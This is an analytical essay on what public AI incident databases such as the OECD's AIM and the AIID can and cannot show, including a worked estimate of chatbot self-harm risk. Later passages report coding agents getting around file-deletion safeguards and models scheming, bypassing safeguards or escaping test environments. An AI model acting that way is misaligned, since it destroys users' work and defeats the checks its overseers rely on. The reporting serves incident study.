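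AIM's great advantage is that it checks the world's news every day, so it can pick up a fraud in Hyderabad or a fake photograph in Egypt without depending on a volunteer's spare time or interests. It also fills in the same fields for every record, which has proved hard to do by hand at the AIID. In 2024, the AIID's two main classification schemes covered only 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents. People who applied one of the schemes still disagreed after several rounds of work on the definitions and examples.

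The AIID is better for finding out what happened in a particular case. An editor has read the sources, tried to separate allegation from established fact, and joined later reports to the original event. Under the guide, editors should revise or remove a record if new evidence shows that material reported as a deepfake was authentic. AIM's published method has no such step. The AIID's editors check a record against its sources but do not investigate the event themselves. Their work is still a considerable advantage for a study of 50 cases, because a reader using AIM would have to do most of it.

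### Language models on human-edited records

The two approaches can be combined. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds existing incidents similar to a new report, so that AIID editors can match the report to an incident faster. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model later in the process, to classify records after editors have chosen and grouped the reports.

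The tracker grew out of a tool by Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. For each incident, the tool sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The first produced a summary, a list of harms and a classification of the risk. The second used only that list to rate the severity of each harm, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

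The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, which rates 13 types of harm, from physical injury to child sexual exploitation, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts' ratings match each other, but the full study has not yet been published.

This design gives every AIID incident a consistent set of labels, and the model can reclassify the whole collection whenever the categories change. But the model cannot correct for bias in which incidents people submitted. Even if it rates all of the Kosovo cases accurately, the number of those cases in a chart of the results would still depend on what Atherton was reading that spring.

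## What do the rising counts show, and what do they miss?

According to the OECD, AIM held about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026. The total reached 16,379 by mid-July and 19,565 on 3 December, 43% more than in February. A running total can rise even when fewer incidents occur each month, so the pace of growth is more informative. Net growth was about 20 records a day until mid-July, 21 a day from then until 12 November, and 30 a day over the next three weeks. The faster growth after 12 November could be due to more harm, heavier news coverage, or a slowdown in the OECD's removal of old records.

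Because AIM applies the hazard label so loosely, some of the growth may also come from talk about AI. Five of the nine records dated 2 December were warnings, including one from Elon Musk that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. AIM gave Musk's warning the harm type "Physical (death)", so a chart by harm type would include it with fatal crashes unless the user filtered out hazards.

In its February 2026 working paper on trends in AIM's records, the OECD groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks how media attention shifts between subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. A theme's share of the coverage may be increasing, intermittent or declining. A declining share doesn't mean fewer incidents. If privacy accounted for 20 of 100 records one year and 30 of 300 the next, its records would have risen by half while its share fell from 20%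 to 10%. The OECD accordingly describes some themes as receiving "comparatively less coverage" and does not claim that they cause less harm.

Others take the totals more literally. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the drug company Roche asked how many healthcare incidents and hazards "will occur" between February and May 2026, according to the OECD (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The answer was to come from the monthly totals on AIM's chart, so forecasters had to predict what would go wrong in healthcare, what journalists would cover, and how AIM's models would label the coverage.

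### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD adjusts for the growth in coverage. Since at least February 2026, it has stated on AIM's front page that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In its January talk at the AAAI conference, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their "relative incidence rate", the number of incidents divided by the number of AI-related events the system detects, was stable. The two statements may differ because they cover different periods.

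The OECD divides AI incidents by AI news events, whereas an incidence rate in epidemiology divides new cases by the population at risk. The OECD's share therefore can't show whether AI use is becoming more harmful. Suppose AIM finds 10 incidents among 1,000 AI events in one month, and 20 among 3,000 a year later. Incidents have doubled, but the share has fallen by a third, from 1% to 0.67%, because AI news has tripled. Assuming AIM caught the same fraction of incidents both times, harm per use has halved if people now use AI four times as much, but doubled if they use it the same amount as before.

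The amount of AI news also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. Many product launches or a fall in AI stock prices lower the share of AI news that is about incidents, and a quiet month for business news raises it. This share would track risk only if AI news grew in proportion to AI use and journalists reported a constant fraction of the harm.

The measure does at least show whether reports of harm are growing faster than AI news in general, and by the OECD's figures, they are not. Growing interest in AI could therefore explain the whole rise in AIM's counts, but so could a rise in harm that happened to match the growth in AI news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page states that incidents and hazards increase as AI use grows. That is plausible, but AIM's counts cannot confirm it without a measure of use.

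### Separating harm from use and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes three things: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Their argument can be written as a product:

records = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × records per harm

The number of records per harm is below one if most harms go unreported, and duplicates push it up. Suppose exposure to AI triples, harm per exposure halves, and records per harm double. The count then triples (3 × ½ × 2), even though each use of AI has become half as dangerous.

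To separate the terms, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and the period to cover. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is an authoritative record, such as mandatory crash filings. If none exists, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst should abstain.

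The two trends together place the risk in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A risk is "Unclassifiable" if there is not enough evidence to establish both trends. A "Mitigating" risk can still cause more total harm each year if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls.

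### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues consider people in the United States who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

AIM had eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of distinct cases therefore tripled, and the number of matching records per case rose slightly more than threefold, from eight to about 26.

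The AIID's figures were even harder to interpret. Its matches rose from two to 12, but only six were about individual people, while three were safety tests and three were composite narratives. When a language model estimated how many harms each record described, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the composite narratives accounted for almost all of that increase. One of them was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

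Mengesha and colleagues based their own estimate on OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied the 0.15% to all of them. For example, an average of 51 million weekly users gives about 77,000 such conversations a week, or 4 million a year.

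OpenAI had also published results on how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From these results, the researchers estimated that about 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Distinct cases in those records | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
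| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased, but the risk per conversation fell by 44%, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "Mitigating". The distinct cases in AIM rose from one to three, exactly as fast as exposure, but that is far too few cases to give a rate.

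The estimate assumes that the 0.15% from October 2025 holds for both years, and that OpenAI's figures hold for its competitors, whose combined share of users grew from about 20% to 40%. It also assumes that users mostly keep to ChatGPT's default model and that teenagers resemble adults, even though most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. A person who has several such conversations in one week counts once, and a conversation that continues into a second week may count twice.

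The fall in harm per exposure also depends on less evidence than the table suggests. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed share of replies that were undesired. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each month. The number of users affects the result only through that weighting. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

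Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to express their uncertainty, assuming that the true harm in each year probably lay between half and double their estimate, and that exposure was within a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave "Mitigating" 58.6% of the weight, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. The researchers set these margins by rough judgement, so the decimal places mean little. "Harm" here means a bad reply, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations ended in an injury.

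The method often yields no result for deliberate attacks. Using AIID data, TIME described an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

An incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In their examples, a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle is likely to get through, but a credit-scoring model penalising people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.

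| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Witnesses see the crash | An applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution | The car was driving itself | The applicant may not know that a model was involved |
| Recording | Police and regulators open files | The pattern exists only in the lender's data |
| Disclosure and reporting | Investigators and journalists ask questions | The lender has little reason to publish, and no applicant can afford to sue |
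| Capture | Many outlets carry the story | There may be no story to find |
| Scope | A death clearly qualifies | Discrimination qualifies, if a report establishes it |

In the credit example, the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Differences at each filter compound into a much larger one. If 90% of one kind of incident passes each of six filters, 53% reaches the database. If 50% of another kind passes each filter, only 1.6% does. Even if the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 of the first for each of the second.

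Comparisons over time would still work if the filters stayed the same. If a database always caught 2% of the cases of a harm, its count would double when the harm doubled, and Mengesha and colleagues cite this as an advantage of comparing trends. But their own AIM figures show that the filters can change quickly. Records per self-harm case more than tripled in a year, presumably because lawsuits and public concern kept the subject in the news.

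### Harms that rarely become news

Counts based on news reports can miss slow harm to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from AIM. One concerned a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. His death made the case news, but journalists have little to report when a child becomes dependent on a chatbot without such a crisis, even though the paper's list of harms includes dependency and compulsive use. The paper's counts can show which harms to children get reported, but not which are most common. Even among the reported cases, 112 lacked enough detail for the researchers to categorise the harm to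 the individual child.

Technical misbehaviour by AI agents is also easy for the press to miss. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched conversations and screenshots that users had shared on X. They looked for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. In some cases, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. Such an event could meet the OECD's test for harm to property, but few newspapers would cover it.

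Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is less likely to explain the whole increase. Like the OECD's share of AI news, however, the comparison does not give a risk rate, because it does not account for the number of people using agents. The sample also comes from one social network, and users can fake screenshots.

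Other incidents are known only to the companies involved. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the OECD's trends paper, large AI companies track incidents and share some information about them but keep most of it confidential. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the firms the agents had breached.

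Many incidents may remain undisclosed. In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped test environments or otherwise misbehaved. AIM held fewer than 19,000 records in total at the time. In December, an OECD blog post about agents escaping from tests at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google linked to a single AIM record for all four companies.

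That contrast overstates what AIM missed. Most of the episodes had no known effect outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so many would not be incidents under the OECD's definition. But the companies do have the denominator that news reports usually lack. Mills cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping its test environment, and tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic can repeat that test on its next model and compare the two rates.

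### Are the counts at least a lower bound?

The OECD acknowledges that its records probably cover only a "subset" of the world's incidents and hazards, but defends them as a useful starting point. This is reasonable, since news covers many harms that no authority records. On 1 December, for example, AIM recorded fake photographs that started a rumour about two South Korean actors. The child-safety study also shows the value of AIM's breadth. Even after excluding duplicates and pure speculation, Jiao and colleagues took 24 times as many incidents from AIM as from the AIID, although they may have counted cases found in both databases under only one.

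Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm.

For chatbots and self-harm, the true number of cases is very likely higher than the count. The 77 records for 2025 are very few compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. But the records document only three distinct cases, so using 77 as a minimum relies on outside evidence that many more cases exist.

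The claim that the count is a minimum is weakest for rare harms that the press covers thoroughly. If robotaxis killed two people in a year and the coverage produced ten records, the count would be five times the true number. These events are also likely to produce the most duplicates, because they stay in the news longest.

AIM's overall total is not a lower bound on incidents either, because it includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm, and false positives such as the break-in to a simulated British network. Other records do not correspond to any particular number of incidents. OECD's *Nearly 50% of voters say deepfakes had some influence on election decision* is an AIM record based on a television discussion of deepfakes in the US presidential election. It cites a survey in which 63% of people said they had seen a political deepfake in the previous 60 days, so it could be counted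 as no specific incident or as thousands.

A sound minimum would include only distinct cases in which someone had confirmed both the harm and AI's role in it. For many harms, it would be too low to be informative. In the simulation by Mengesha and colleagues, the lower bound rules out any smaller amount of harm, but AIM's three self-harm cases for 2025, which involved four harms in total, rule out almost nothing when the central estimate is 4 million. Two minimums also cannot show whether cases rose or fell. At least one case in 2024 and at least three in 2025 would be consistent with a rise from one to three or a fall from 500 to 200.
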